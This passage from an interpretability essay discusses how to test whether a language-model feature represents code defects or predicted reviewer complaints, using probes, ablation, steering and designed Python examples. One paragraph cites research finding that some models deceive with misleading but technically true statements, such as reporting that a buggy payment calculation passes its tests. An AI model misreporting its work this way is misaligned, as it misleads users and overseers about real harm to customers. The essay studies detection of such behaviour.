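Code removes one of the obstacles in these experiments. To find out whether a program raises an error, nobody has to be sure of the answer in advance or agree with anyone else, because they can run it. This makes it possible to separate fact from common belief, which the sets of uncontroversial statements could not do. Consider two lines of Python:

```
assert round(2.5) == 3
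assert round(2.5) == 2
```

An `assert` line raises an error if the condition after it is false. The first line fails because Python 3 rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so `round(2.5)` is 2. Most people would expect the first line to pass and the second to fail. A feature that represents defects should be active on the first line, and one that represents what most people would take for a defect should be active on the second. The experimenter would need to confirm that the model has learned Python's rule, for instance by checking what it predicts as the output of `round(2.5)`.

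Labelling programs by running them also removes the advantage that labelling mistakes gave the human simulator. Suppose reviewers misjudge 50 of 1,000 programs. A probe that predicts their verdicts perfectly now disagrees with 50 labels, while a perfect defect detector disagrees with none. The first probe would still be 95 per cent accurate, so a researcher would have to examine those 50 programs separately to notice the difference.

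An autoencoder feature, like the direction in *Social Priors*, is fixed in advance, so a researcher can use the same probe on different kinds of conversation.

Running a program does not always show whether it has a defect. Testing reveals a defect only if somebody has written the right test, and if a program has no stated purpose, calling it either correct or defective would be arbitrary. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a probe with more than two classes instead of the usual true-or-false probe. A probe for code could likewise have a class for programs with no correct label.

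A detector of defects would also catch problems that a perfect detector of false statements would miss. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. If a model reports that the payment calculation passes all its tests, and no test covers the number of days, the report is true even though the customers pay too much.

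Running the code doesn't separate a defect from a mention of it. A probe trained on accurate labels from terminal sessions could still track the upcoming error message instead of the defect, just as a probe trained on allies could track the answer instead of the bit. The researcher has to add cases in which the two labels differ, taking the defect label from the interpreter and the mention label from what the model expects a speaker to say.

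Mallen and colleagues suggest applying their method to code. A model might learn from poor training data to write insecure programs whenever the prompt resembles that data. Developers could train a probe for vulnerabilities in contexts where they are confident of the answer, then apply it to programs they don't trust. An experiment to test this plan could use two reviewers, Alice, who reports bugs, and Bob, who approves everything. It could also fix the weakness in the original design by making Alice wrong about one kind of bug, such as rounding errors. Her verdict on those programs would then differ from the correct one, which the interpreter would supply.

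## Testing what the rest of the network does with the feature

A probe could pass every test with Alice and Bob and still detect something that the rest of the network doesn't use. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, whether a feature represents a defect depends partly on what later layers do with it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes a way to test this experimentally. On Harding's account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if they can misrepresent it. Different theories of content can specify these criteria in different ways.

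### What a probe's loss shows

To measure information, Harding uses mutual information, which is how much the activations *h* reduce our uncertainty about a property *Z*:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty before we see the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the second term directly for a large network, but a probe puts a limit on it. The probe gives each label a probability, and its loss on a snippet is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. On average, this loss can't be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), because no way of guessing from the activations beats the ideal one. Therefore

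*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − average loss

Suppose that half of all snippets are defective, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and that a probe always gives one label a probability of 90 per cent and that label is correct 90 per cent of the time. The probe's loss is about 0.15 bits when the label is correct and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, which averages 0.47 bits. The activations must carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about defects. A poor probe proves much less, because the activations may carry the information in a form that the probe can't extract.

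Since defects and remarks about them usually occur together, a second probe would probably find information about upcoming remarks in the same activations. The information criterion therefore doesn't help us choose between the defect and mention readings.

### Removing one property and leaving the rest

According to Harding, a system uses information about *Z* if it would do worse at its task with activations that carried less of that information but were otherwise the same. The changed activations must meet two conditions. The ablation condition requires every probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers to become less certain about *Z*. The control condition requires probes for other properties to make almost the same predictions as before.

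The system must also do worse in the expected way. Harding's example is a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If an experimenter removes information about singular and plural and each verb now appears 50 per cent of the time, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, the experimenter has disturbed something else.

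By this standard, Tahimic and Cheng's ablation on Gemma is weak evidence about code correctness. When they removed their "correct code" direction, the model often wrote only comments or nothing. If it had lost only its information about correctness, it should have written programs with more mistakes. They also removed a direction for incorrect code, expecting fewer errors, but this repaired 2.2 per cent of the faulty programs, compared with 5.5 per cent for a control direction.

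A network's features can carry information that has little effect on its answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements deceptively and examined a probe for truth. They ranked autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Turning off 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and turning off 54 flipped 27 per cent. Equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and random sets flipped 1 per cent.

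*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer activations in a vision model that counts objects changed its answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count well from activations that no longer affected the answer.

When Tiwari and colleagues turned off 16 shared features and tested the model on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. This looks more like removing evidence for "True" than like making the model uncertain.

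A code-error feature would raise the same problem. It is inactive on most sound code, so later layers probably treat a value of zero as a sign that nothing is wrong. Setting it to zero on broken code therefore gives those layers false information. To remove the information instead, an experimenter can give the feature its value from a randomly chosen snippet, so that its activity no longer depends on whether this code is broken.

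### Why defects and mentions are hard to separate

The control condition is difficult to meet when two properties share part of the same activations. Suppose that a probe for defects reads the direction *d* and a probe for mentions reads the direction *m*, both of length 1, and that the cosine of the angle between them is *c*. Removing everything along *d* changes the activations to *h*′ and the mention probe's reading to *m* · *h*′:

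*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h*)*d*

*m* · *h*′ = *m* · *h* − *c*(*d* · *h*)

If *c* is 0.8 and *d* · *h* is 10, removing *d* lowers the mention reading by 8. The model might then predict reviewers' comments badly even if it uses only *m* to predict them. The experimenter can avoid this by removing only the part of *d* perpendicular to *m*, but some information about defects then remains.

No choice of directions removes the correlation between code being defective and a remark following it. If remarks follow 90 per cent of defective snippets and 10 per cent of sound ones, and half of all snippets are defective, then knowing whether a remark will follow gives 0.53 bits of information about whether the code is defective. Activations that predicted remarks perfectly would have to carry at least that much information about defects, and removing all of it would make the predictions worse.

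Harding's ablation condition is easier to meet because it requires only a reduction. Harding also mentions a referee's suggestion to run the experiment on inputs where the two properties are uncorrelated. For code, these could be equal numbers of broken and sound programs, each shown once with a reviewer who comments on everything and once with one who approves everything. Harding accepts that if we cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

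Another approach is to replace the activations from a broken program with those from the same program without the defect. But this removes the information about the defect only if the model correctly represented the second program as sound, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to establish.

How researchers find a direction affects what they remove when they ablate it. The average-difference direction that Ribeiro and colleagues used also picks up length and style, so ablating it could hurt a model's coding for reasons unrelated to defects.

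### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Most automatic labels describe the text that activates a feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) also described features by the words they make more likely. One feature they studied activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but turning it up makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

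They tested each kind of description in two ways. In the first test, a language model used the description to write some sentences that should activate the feature and some that should not. In the second, another model had to use the description to pick out the text generated while that feature was being steered. Input-based descriptions usually did better on the first test and output-based ones on the second. Combining the two kinds generally did best on both.

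In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov gave each feature two scores based on the 20 tokens its direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20, and the output score measures how much turning the feature up promotes them. Few features scored highly on both. A feature in an early layer of Gemma was active on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature in a later layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

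Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. A feature that is active on bugs but fails to steer the model may therefore still carry information about bugs. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. The Claude 3 Sonnet code-error feature comes from a middle layer, so it may have an intermediate function that neither kind of description captures.

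An input feature can represent the likelihood of a mention. For example, a feature that responds to a reviewer's record of harshness might represent a coming complaint. An output feature can also represent defects, since a defect feature might directly promote the word "error", among other effects.

Lindsey and colleagues show how a model can use a fact without being about to output it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", they found separate features for Texas and for saying "Austin". They traced the connections between features in a more readable approximation of the model, then tested them by steering Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and Claude produced the names of other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital"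 features made it produce words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones from a prompt about Oakland, Claude completed the sentence with "Sacramento".

Claude used the Texas features even though the next word was not "Texas". *ADAG* (2026) steered a group of units labelled "capital city first token" in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a similar question, and the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4 per cent. How the model uses the state seems to depend on what else is active.

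Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found a similar division on several prompts, where features for saying particular words appeared in later layers than features that carried over from one city to another.

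Researchers can also study a feature's role without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each feature's weights with those of the surrounding model. The weights that read from the activations suggest which tokens switch the feature on, and those that write to them suggest which tokens it promotes. Comparing the feature with the next attention layer, which moves information between tokens, shows whether the feature changes which earlier tokens a token draws information from, or how much later tokens draw from it. Liu and Deng checked these predictions by turning features off. Features they expected to promote a particular token had a larger effect on it than matched features in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the comparison.

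A code-error feature might therefore make later tokens attend to the faulty line without having any direct connection to the word "error". This would help the model repair the line or mention the fault, so the experimenter still has to find out which tasks depend on the feature.

### Four tasks for a bug feature

Consider a function that should return the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
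    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

`largest` works for most lists, but `largest([-3, -1])` returns 0 instead of −1. Python reports no error, so predicting the program's output is a different task from predicting whether someone will mention the defect. With the misspelled `add`, the two tasks are the same because the output is an error message.

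The experimenter shows the model the function, its purpose and the record of a reviewer who reports every bug, then asks it to predict what `largest([-3, -1])` prints, give an input on which the function fails, write the next version of the file, or predict the reviewer's comment. The table shows what should happen if the experimenter sets the feature to zero.

| Task | Normal answer | Defect reading | Mention reading |
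|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | `0` | `-1` | `0` |
| Give a failing input | `[-3, -1]` | "None" | `[-3, -1]` |
| Write the next version | Starts from `numbers[0]` | Keeps `best = 0` | Starts from `numbers[0]` |
| Predict the comment | "Fails on negative numbers" | "Looks good to me" | "Looks good to me" |

If the feature represents the defect, the model should treat the function as if it worked and do worse on all four tasks. If the feature represents only the likelihood of a mention, the model should do worse mainly on the comment. The experimenter should use many such functions and keep only those on which the unaltered model gets all four tasks right.

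"Fix this function" implies that something is wrong, so the model could repair the function without using the feature. The experimenter should instead ask for the next version, include sound functions in the test, and allow "none" as an answer to the second request. The requests should come after the code and the reviewer's record. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations on the code will then be identical in all four prompts, and the experimenter can make the same change to each.

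Finding a failing input is a better test than predicting the output because it requires comparing what the function does with what it should do. A model could work out the output by following the loop step by step, without detecting that the result is wrong. If so, it would still predict the output correctly after the ablation, even if the feature represented defects.

Harm to the repair task also doesn't settle whether the feature represents a defect or a likely complaint. Programmers tend to change the lines that reviewers complain about, so a model might choose which line to change by predicting complaints. To check this, the experimenter can repeat the task with a reviewer who approves everything. If the feature remains active and the repair still depends on it, the feature probably doesn't represent a predicted complaint.

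Ablation can also harm a model's coding in general. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the effect on the intended target by the average effect on everything else, and treats a ratio near 1 as general damage. An experimenter could similarly compare the effects on broken and sound functions. Suppose that replacing the feature's value with one from a random snippet lowers accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent on broken functions and from 80 to 78 per cent on sound ones. The ratio is 15, so the damage is fairly specific to broken functions. If accuracy on sound functions instead falls to 52 per cent, the ratio is only about 1.1.

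Even a specific effect on all four tasks would not rule out the text-cue reading. If the feature represents only the pattern `best = 0`, and later layers use that pattern as evidence of a fault, removing the feature could still worsen performance on every task. Ruling this out requires presenting the same fault through different kinds of text, as in the `lookup` experiment.

### Limits of ablation and steering

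Steering can push activations so far from their usual values that the results reveal little about normal operation. Tahimic and Cheng used a strength of 29 for their "correct code" direction but 287 for their "incorrect code" direction. Steering with the second direction made Gemma repeat the digit 8, and the control feature also wrecked the output at that strength. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues discarded about 24 per cent of the outputs at one layer because the text was too short, repetitive or incoherent. The negative values that Templeton and colleagues used on the Claude 3 Sonnet feature raise a similar concern. An experimenter can reduce the risk by using only values that the feature takes on ordinary code.

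Steering one feature also affects its neighbours, the features with similar directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, pushing the activations 10 units along one moves them 3 units along the other. Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours generally needed less steering to make a model refuse requests, perhaps because the neighbours contributed to the effect. A defect feature might similarly seem to cause complaints because its direction is close to that of a "say there is an error" feature.

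Ablating a single feature can remove too little. An autoencoder may split a single concept in the model into several features, such as one for wrong starting values and another for wrong loop limits, and turning off one would leave the others working. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features only by their statistical scores was suboptimal for steering, and that including related split features could help. But ablating a whole group could remove a mention feature along with the defect features. Ablating the group would then affect all four tasks, even if one of its features affected only comments.

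The rest of the network may also compensate when a feature is removed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing properly, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components can partly make up for missing ones within a single run, so a feature could contribute to all four tasks even though removing it causes little harm.

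Later components may use the same feature for different purposes. One might use it to find the faulty line, while another uses it to predict the comment "Fails on negative numbers". Turning the feature off affects both. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what job it does, and suggest changing particular paths through the network to learn what it does. An experimenter could block only the feature's path to the component that helps predict comments. If the predicted comments get worse but the repairs don't, the repairs don't depend on that prediction.

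## Misrepresentation cases that would separate defect from mention

Turning a feature off can show which tasks depend on it, but not whether its activation was accurate. That can depend on whether the feature represents defects or the likelihood of a mention. Suppose a code-error feature is inactive on a tidy calculation that charges a customer for one day too many, and the only reviewer approves everything. The feature has missed a defect under the first interpretation, but it is correct under the second because nobody will mention the error.

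Any claim about what a feature represents implies cases in which the feature would be wrong, so an experimenter can look for cases that are mistakes on one reading but not on another. The payment calculation is one. Another is a correct `add` function that is about to go to a reviewer who reports a bug in every file. The third is `print("1 / 0")`, which looks suspicious but only prints those characters, shown to the reviewer who approves everything. The fourth is the misspelled `add` in a file that lists one program after another, with no comments, output or corrections. In the text-cue column, the assumed cues are a slash followed by a zero and a name that matches nothing else in the code.

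| Case | Defect reading | Mention reading | Text-cue reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect that nobody notices | Active: right. Inactive: wrong | Active: wrong. Inactive: right | Active: wrong. Inactive: right |
| A reviewer's false alarm | Active: wrong. Inactive: right | Active: right. Inactive: wrong | Active: wrong. Inactive: right |
| Sound code that looks suspicious | Active: wrong. Inactive: right | Active: wrong. Inactive: right | Active: right. Inactive: wrong |
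| A defect with no room for comment | Active: right. Inactive: wrong | Active: wrong. Inactive: right | Active: right. Inactive: wrong |

One mistake doesn't refute either reading, because representations can be wrong. If the feature is inactive on the payment calculation, a defender of the defect reading can answer that the model failed to detect the extra day. The experimenter can check this by separately prompting the model for an input on which the calculation goes wrong. If the model produces one, this answer is less convincing, although the model may check for the fault only when prompted to. If the feature is active on the payment calculation, a defender of the mention reading has to claim that the model overestimated the chance of a complaint. The probabilities the model assigns to the reviewer's next words would show whether it did.

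### Varying the defect and the mention separately

These cases involve different programs, so a difference in the feature's activity could have many causes. A better test would vary the defect and the likelihood of a mention separately and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Existing experiments only partly do this. In Melo and colleagues' pairs, the text changes along with the defect. Ribeiro and colleagues' edits and rewrites help separate defects from surface cues but not from mentions.

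The line that fails can stay the same if its correctness depends on something elsewhere in the prompt:

```
a = [3, 5, 8]
print(a[len(a)/2])
```

Python 2 discards the remainder when dividing whole numbers, so `len(a)/2` is 1 and the program prints 5. In Python 3, `len(a)/2` is 1.5, and the program stops with an error because list positions must be whole numbers. The experimenter can set the version with a first line that ends in either `python2` or `python3`. A feature that responds only to the text of the division will be equally active in both versions.

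The version number might affect the feature by itself, so the experiment also needs lines that fail only in Python 2. One is `a.clear()`, which empties a list in Python 3 but raises an error in Python 2. If the feature is more active on the division under Python 3 and on `a.clear()` under Python 2, the version number alone can't explain the difference.

To vary the likelihood of a mention, the experimenter keeps the code fixed and changes the reviewer's instructions. In one condition, the reviewer may comment only on layout. In the other, the reviewer must be likely to complain even if the code is sound. A careful reviewer would be unsuitable, since they would object to the division under Python 3 but accept it under Python 2. The instructions should therefore ignore the version. The prompts could contain "Object to layout, not to division inside an index" and "Object to division inside an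 index, not to layout". They use the same words, and neither contains a word like "bug", which might activate a defect feature even if the model judges the code correctly.

Many other cues change the odds of a defect as well as the odds of a complaint. If the prompt describes the author as a novice, both become more likely, so a defect feature should respond too. A reviewer's record of rejecting changes has the same problem if the same programmer wrote all of them. Instructions that the reviewer received before seeing the code avoid this problem because they aren't evidence about the code.

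The instructions should also come before the code in the prompt. Most language models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after the code can't affect the feature's activity on the division, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't track mentions. Alternatively, the experimenter can measure the feature later, such as at the start of the reviewer's comment, but by then the model is preparing to write that comment, and a different feature may be driving it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in two families of models, the circuits that encode a concept and those that generate text about it did not causally overlap. If the same holds for code, the experiment may find one feature that tracks defects and another that tracks mentions.

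Before looking at the feature, the experimenter has to confirm that the model's predictions reflect both cues. In a separate terminal session, the model should predict `5` under Python 2 and an error message under Python 3. In the review, only one of the two instructions should lead it to predict a complaint that the division will fail. Models sometimes don't keep to the characters they are given, and if this one still predicts a complaint about the division from the layout reviewer, the experiment has not separated a defect from a mention. The review should also come last in the file, since an error message after it would be another mention.

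### Reading the four averages

Suppose the experimenter runs many programs like this and gets the following average activity, on a scale where 1 is the feature's average on obvious bugs. The numbers are invented.

| | No complaint expected | Complaint expected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Broken code | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A defect raises the activity by 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 when no complaint is likely and by 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 when one is, so the defect effect, which is the average of the two, is 0.75. An expected complaint raises the activity by 0.10 whether the code is sound or broken, so the mention effect is 0.10. These effects are roughly what the defect reading predicts. If the feature represented the likelihood of a mention, the mention effect should be large and the defect effect small.

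| Pattern | Neither | Defect only | Mention only | Both | Defect effect | Mention effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows defects | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Mostly follows mentions | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Active for either | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Active only for both together | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
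| Adds the two | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The last three patterns have the same two effects but suggest different things about the feature. If the feature is active for either a defect or a likely complaint, it may have the disjunctive content "defect or likely complaint". If it is active only when both are present, it may represent a defect that someone will mention, which is the over-specific content discussed in connection with Millikan's theory. If its activation is the sum of separate responses to each, it may be a mixture of two features that the autoencoder failed to separate. Reporting only the two effects would hide these differences.

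High accuracy would hide the small mention effect in the original result. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) shows this with two scores for a property *T*, where *N* is some other property that often accompanies it:

*s*₁ = *T*  and  *s*₂ = *T* + *αN*, with 0 < *α* < 1

*T* and *N* are each 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. The score *s*₂ is at most *α* without *T* and at least 1 with it, so a threshold between *α* and 1 detects *T* perfectly. The score *s*₁ also detects *T* perfectly, but only *s*₂ changes with *N* when *T* is fixed. In the invented result, *α* is 0.10 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 correctly classifies the code behind all four averages as broken or sound, even though the feature also responds to the reviewer.

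The averages don't show why the feature responds to the reviewer. The instruction to object to division may have made the model slightly more likely to treat the code as defective, in which case the feature represents defects and the extra 0.10 is a mistake. Or likely complaints may be a small part of what the feature represents. To test which is true, the experimenter can give the model the same instruction and ask it to predict the program's output. If the instruction makes the model more likely to predict an error from a sound program, it has changed how the model assesses the code.

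Averages can also hide how the feature behaves on individual programs. The 0.80 for unmentioned defects could mean that the feature is moderately active on every broken program, or that it is fully active on 80 of 100 and inactive on the other 20. Suppose the second is true, and the model correctly predicts that the 80 will fail but wrongly predicts that most of the 20 will run, perhaps because it gets Python 3 division wrong. The feature then tracks the model's predictions about the code, including its mistakes, even though all 100 programs are broken and nobody is going to mention the defects. This would be better evidence for the defect reading than the average is, because a feature that represents the likelihood of a mention should not differ between the 20 programs and the 80.

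### Correcting the feature

An experimenter can also test for a suspected mistake by intervening on it. Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, and proposes checking whether it has by correcting the activations and seeing if the system does its task better. In Harding's imagined example, BERT, an older language model, has learned to judge grammar but rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, so they change the activations so that part-of-speech probes move towards "noun" while probes for other properties give almost the same answers as before. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word.

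Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. If the activations carry no information about parts of speech, they don't misrepresent "waltzes". Misrepresentation also requires later layers to interpret the activations in a way that can be true or false of the word.

For code, the experimenter can correct the feature to match either the true defect label or the true mention label. The useful programs are those where the two labels disagree, because correcting the feature by one label makes it wrong by the other. The table gives the expected effect on two tasks, writing the next version of the file, which should repair broken code and leave sound code alone, and predicting the reviewer's comment.

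| Code | Reviewer objects to | Feature | Change | If it represents defects | If it represents likely mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Layout | Inactive | Turn on, to match the defect | Next version improves | Predicted comment gets worse |
| Broken | Layout | Active | Turn off, to match the lack of a complaint | Next version gets worse | Predicted comment improves |
| Sound | Division | Inactive | Turn on, to match the complaint | Next version gets worse | Predicted comment improves |
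| Sound | Division | Active | Turn off, to match the sound code | Next version improves | Predicted comment gets worse |

Suppose the feature is inactive on 100 broken programs whose reviewer comments only on layout. The model repairs 20 of them and predicts the right kind of comment for 90. If turning the feature on raises the repairs to 65 and leaves the correct predictions at about 90, its inactivity had misrepresented the code. If the repairs stay at 20 and the correct predictions drop to 40, its inactivity had correctly represented what the reviewer would mention, and turning it on introduced the error.

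Turning the feature on might make the model edit more, and some of the extra edits would fix the fault by luck. The experimenter should therefore check that the model changes `/` to `//`, which divides and discards the remainder in both versions of Python, and doesn't rewrite other lines at random. The test also needs programs that the model fails to repair while the feature is inactive, because correcting the feature can't help with programs it already repairs.

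Changing a single feature may also fall short of the correction Harding describes, because other features can carry the same wrong information. Copying all the activations from a similar program that the model handled well would not necessarily make that correction either. Harding points out that this shows what would happen if this part of the network were in the state it was in for the other program, which may differ from the state it would be in if it represented this program correctly.

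### An error or a second meaning?

Interpretability researchers often call a feature "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things. Petersen and Wentworth (2025) argue in the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that some of these features may have a single meaning and sometimes be wrong. They imagine an image model with a direction for horses that, like the state in Fodor's example, is also active on a cow at night. A researcher who looks for a direction active if and only if there is a horse will not find one, and may conclude that the model's real horse direction represents several things. Correlations can't show whether the direction has a second meaning or misrepresents the cow as a horse.

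*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of why information alone doesn't identify errors. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches for objects in the wrong place, and a natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their visual system carries just as much information about those locations as anyone else's. Identifying an error also requires a standard, such as the task the system performs.

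Researchers often add such a standard without arguing for it. Tahimic and Cheng report that their feature for predicting correct code had a recall of 0.828 and a precision of only 0.362. They explain that it mistakes well-formatted wrong programs for correct ones. These count as mistakes because Tahimic and Cheng scored the feature against the programs' tests. If it represents neat formatting, it may not have made a mistake at all. (Since they measured it before the model had written any code, it could only have been a forecast of neat formatting.)

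*Readout Representation* (2025) defines misrepresentation as a difference between what a chosen decoder recovers from the activations and the true value. The feature's activity on sound code is therefore an error if the decoder is for defects, but may be correct if it is for upcoming complaints. This definition makes the choice of standard explicit but doesn't establish which decoder to choose.

A similar problem arises when researchers describe a network by a simpler algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that judges whether pairs of objects are the same, and that almost perfectly follows a simple procedure. On one pair of different objects, it enters the state it normally enters for matching ones. We can say that the network follows the simple procedure and misrepresented this pair. But we could also say that it follows, without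 error, a more complicated procedure that makes an exception for this pair. The paper concludes that intermediate states can misrepresent only if there is some reason to prefer a less accurate description of the network. For example, the simpler description might predict more, or the larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it.

In the code case, the experimenter can test whether new information corrects the feature's activity. The prompt could show the division line with no version number, then state that the program runs under Python 2, and then show the line again. The reviewer's instruction to object to division would stay in force throughout. Suppose the feature is active the first time and inactive the second. We would expect this change if the activity expressed a judgement about the code. A feature that represents likely mentions should stay active, because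 a complaint is just as likely as before.

### Mistakes as bad predictions

Petersen and Wentworth look to training for a standard of misrepresentation, as teleosemantic theories do, though they don't claim this is necessarily the best solution. A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes a standard that doesn't depend on history, under which responding to the cow with a "horse" state is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. It is a mistake if you expect to see a horse when someone turns on a light. But if you think brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, "horse, or cow at night" may be an accurate description of the state.

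By this standard, the Claude 3 Sonnet feature was wrong about `repeat("hello", -1)` only if its activity led the model to expect an error message. However, the same activation can lead to good predictions about one thing and bad ones about another. If the feature is active on the sound Python 2 program whose reviewer objects to every division, the model may correctly predict the complaint but wrongly predict that the program will fail. Whether the activity was a mistake then depends on which prediction we use to judge it. Petersen raises a related worry in the dialogue. A language model that writes that the earth is flat is wrong by our standards, but it may be predicting the next word well. If only predictions of the actual next words count, a feature that misses an unmentioned defect has made no mistake, and the standard favours the mention reading from the start. The experimenter can avoid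 this bias by testing several kinds of prediction about the same program, including its output when it runs.

A useful feature may also give many false alarms. Baker and colleagues point out that an animal may benefit from a representation of nearby predators that is triggered too easily, since fleeing from nothing does less harm than failing to flee. A language model's errors are also penalised unequally. Giving an error message a probability of 20 per cent when none appears adds −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits of loss, while giving it 1 per cent when one does appear adds −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits. So training may favour a feature that is slightly active on a lot of sound code.

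Slight activity on one sound program isn't necessarily a mistake. The feature may represent a 20 per cent chance of a defect, which one sound program can't disprove. The experimenter would have to collect many ordinary programs with the same level of activity and check whether about a fifth are defective.

Another comment on the dialogue distinguishes misrepresentation from *mismeasurement*, where an apparent mistake comes from the researchers' tools. If an autoencoder's "cat" feature is also active on raccoons, the model may be confusing them with cats, or the autoencoder may have found a slightly wrong direction. Even if the model does confuse them at that point, later parts of the network may correct the mistake. In the crossed experiment, if the feature is active on sound code but the model predicts the output correctly and leaves the code alone, the model as a whole has not mistaken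 the code for broken. Either the feature is not quite the direction the model uses, or something later corrects it.

### Mistakes that never vary

The experiments above compare cases in which the feature is right about defects with cases in which it is wrong. But a representation might be wrong in the same way every time. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici argued in 2013 that such *reliable misrepresentation* is possible, and that causal theories of content have trouble with it. One example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a representation of objects as "intrinsically heavy". Nothing has this property, since an object's weight depends on where it is, yet the same objects on earth trigger the representation every time. A theory on which a representation gets its content from the right cause can't explain this example, because nothing intrinsically heavy exists to be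 that cause.

Mendelovici's evidence that people represent objects as intrinsically heavy is that this explains an inference they make. Someone who represents a rock this way will reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it would be hard to lift on the moon. Marc Artiga defended teleosemantics against these examples, and Mendelovici replied in 2016 with a refined version of the argument.

A code-error feature could be reliably wrong about one kind of program while being right about others. In Python, `"ab" * -1` gives an empty string and no error. Suppose a model's feature is active on every negative repetition like this. It could be a defect feature that is always wrong about negative repetitions, or it could represent "defect or negative repetition". More examples of the same kind won't distinguish the two, but a new situation might. The experimenter can put `"ab" * -1` at the start of a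 longer program and have the model predict what the program prints at the end. If the model predicts that the program will stop before the last line, it is treating the negative repetition as a defect.

Whether a consistent mistake survives training depends on what it is about. If the model always expected a complaint after negative repetitions and none ever came, training would gradually remove the expectation. A mistaken belief about the code can survive longer if programmers share it, because their complaints make the feature's activity useful for predicting text. So if a feature is consistently wrong about exactly the sound code that people wrongly complain about, that is some evidence for the mention reading. The evidence is weak if the model makes the same mistake when it predicts the program's output, since it may then have learned the programmers' belief about the code as well as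 their habit of complaining.

### Must a representation be able to go wrong?

Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, rejects Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. Harding's reason is that correct representation should help explain success and misrepresentation should help explain failure. Yetman replies that accuracy and success are too loosely linked. If you hold an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round, you will reliably get lost. And a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with a map that is right only about the highways as with a perfect one. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false.

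This objection affects how to read Harding's correction test. If later layers misuse an accurate feature, as the lost traveller misuses the map, correcting it elsewhere might make the output worse. A feature could also be wrong about nearly all Python 2 code without causing trouble in a model that people use only for Python 3. So a feature may be wrong even if correcting it doesn't improve the output.

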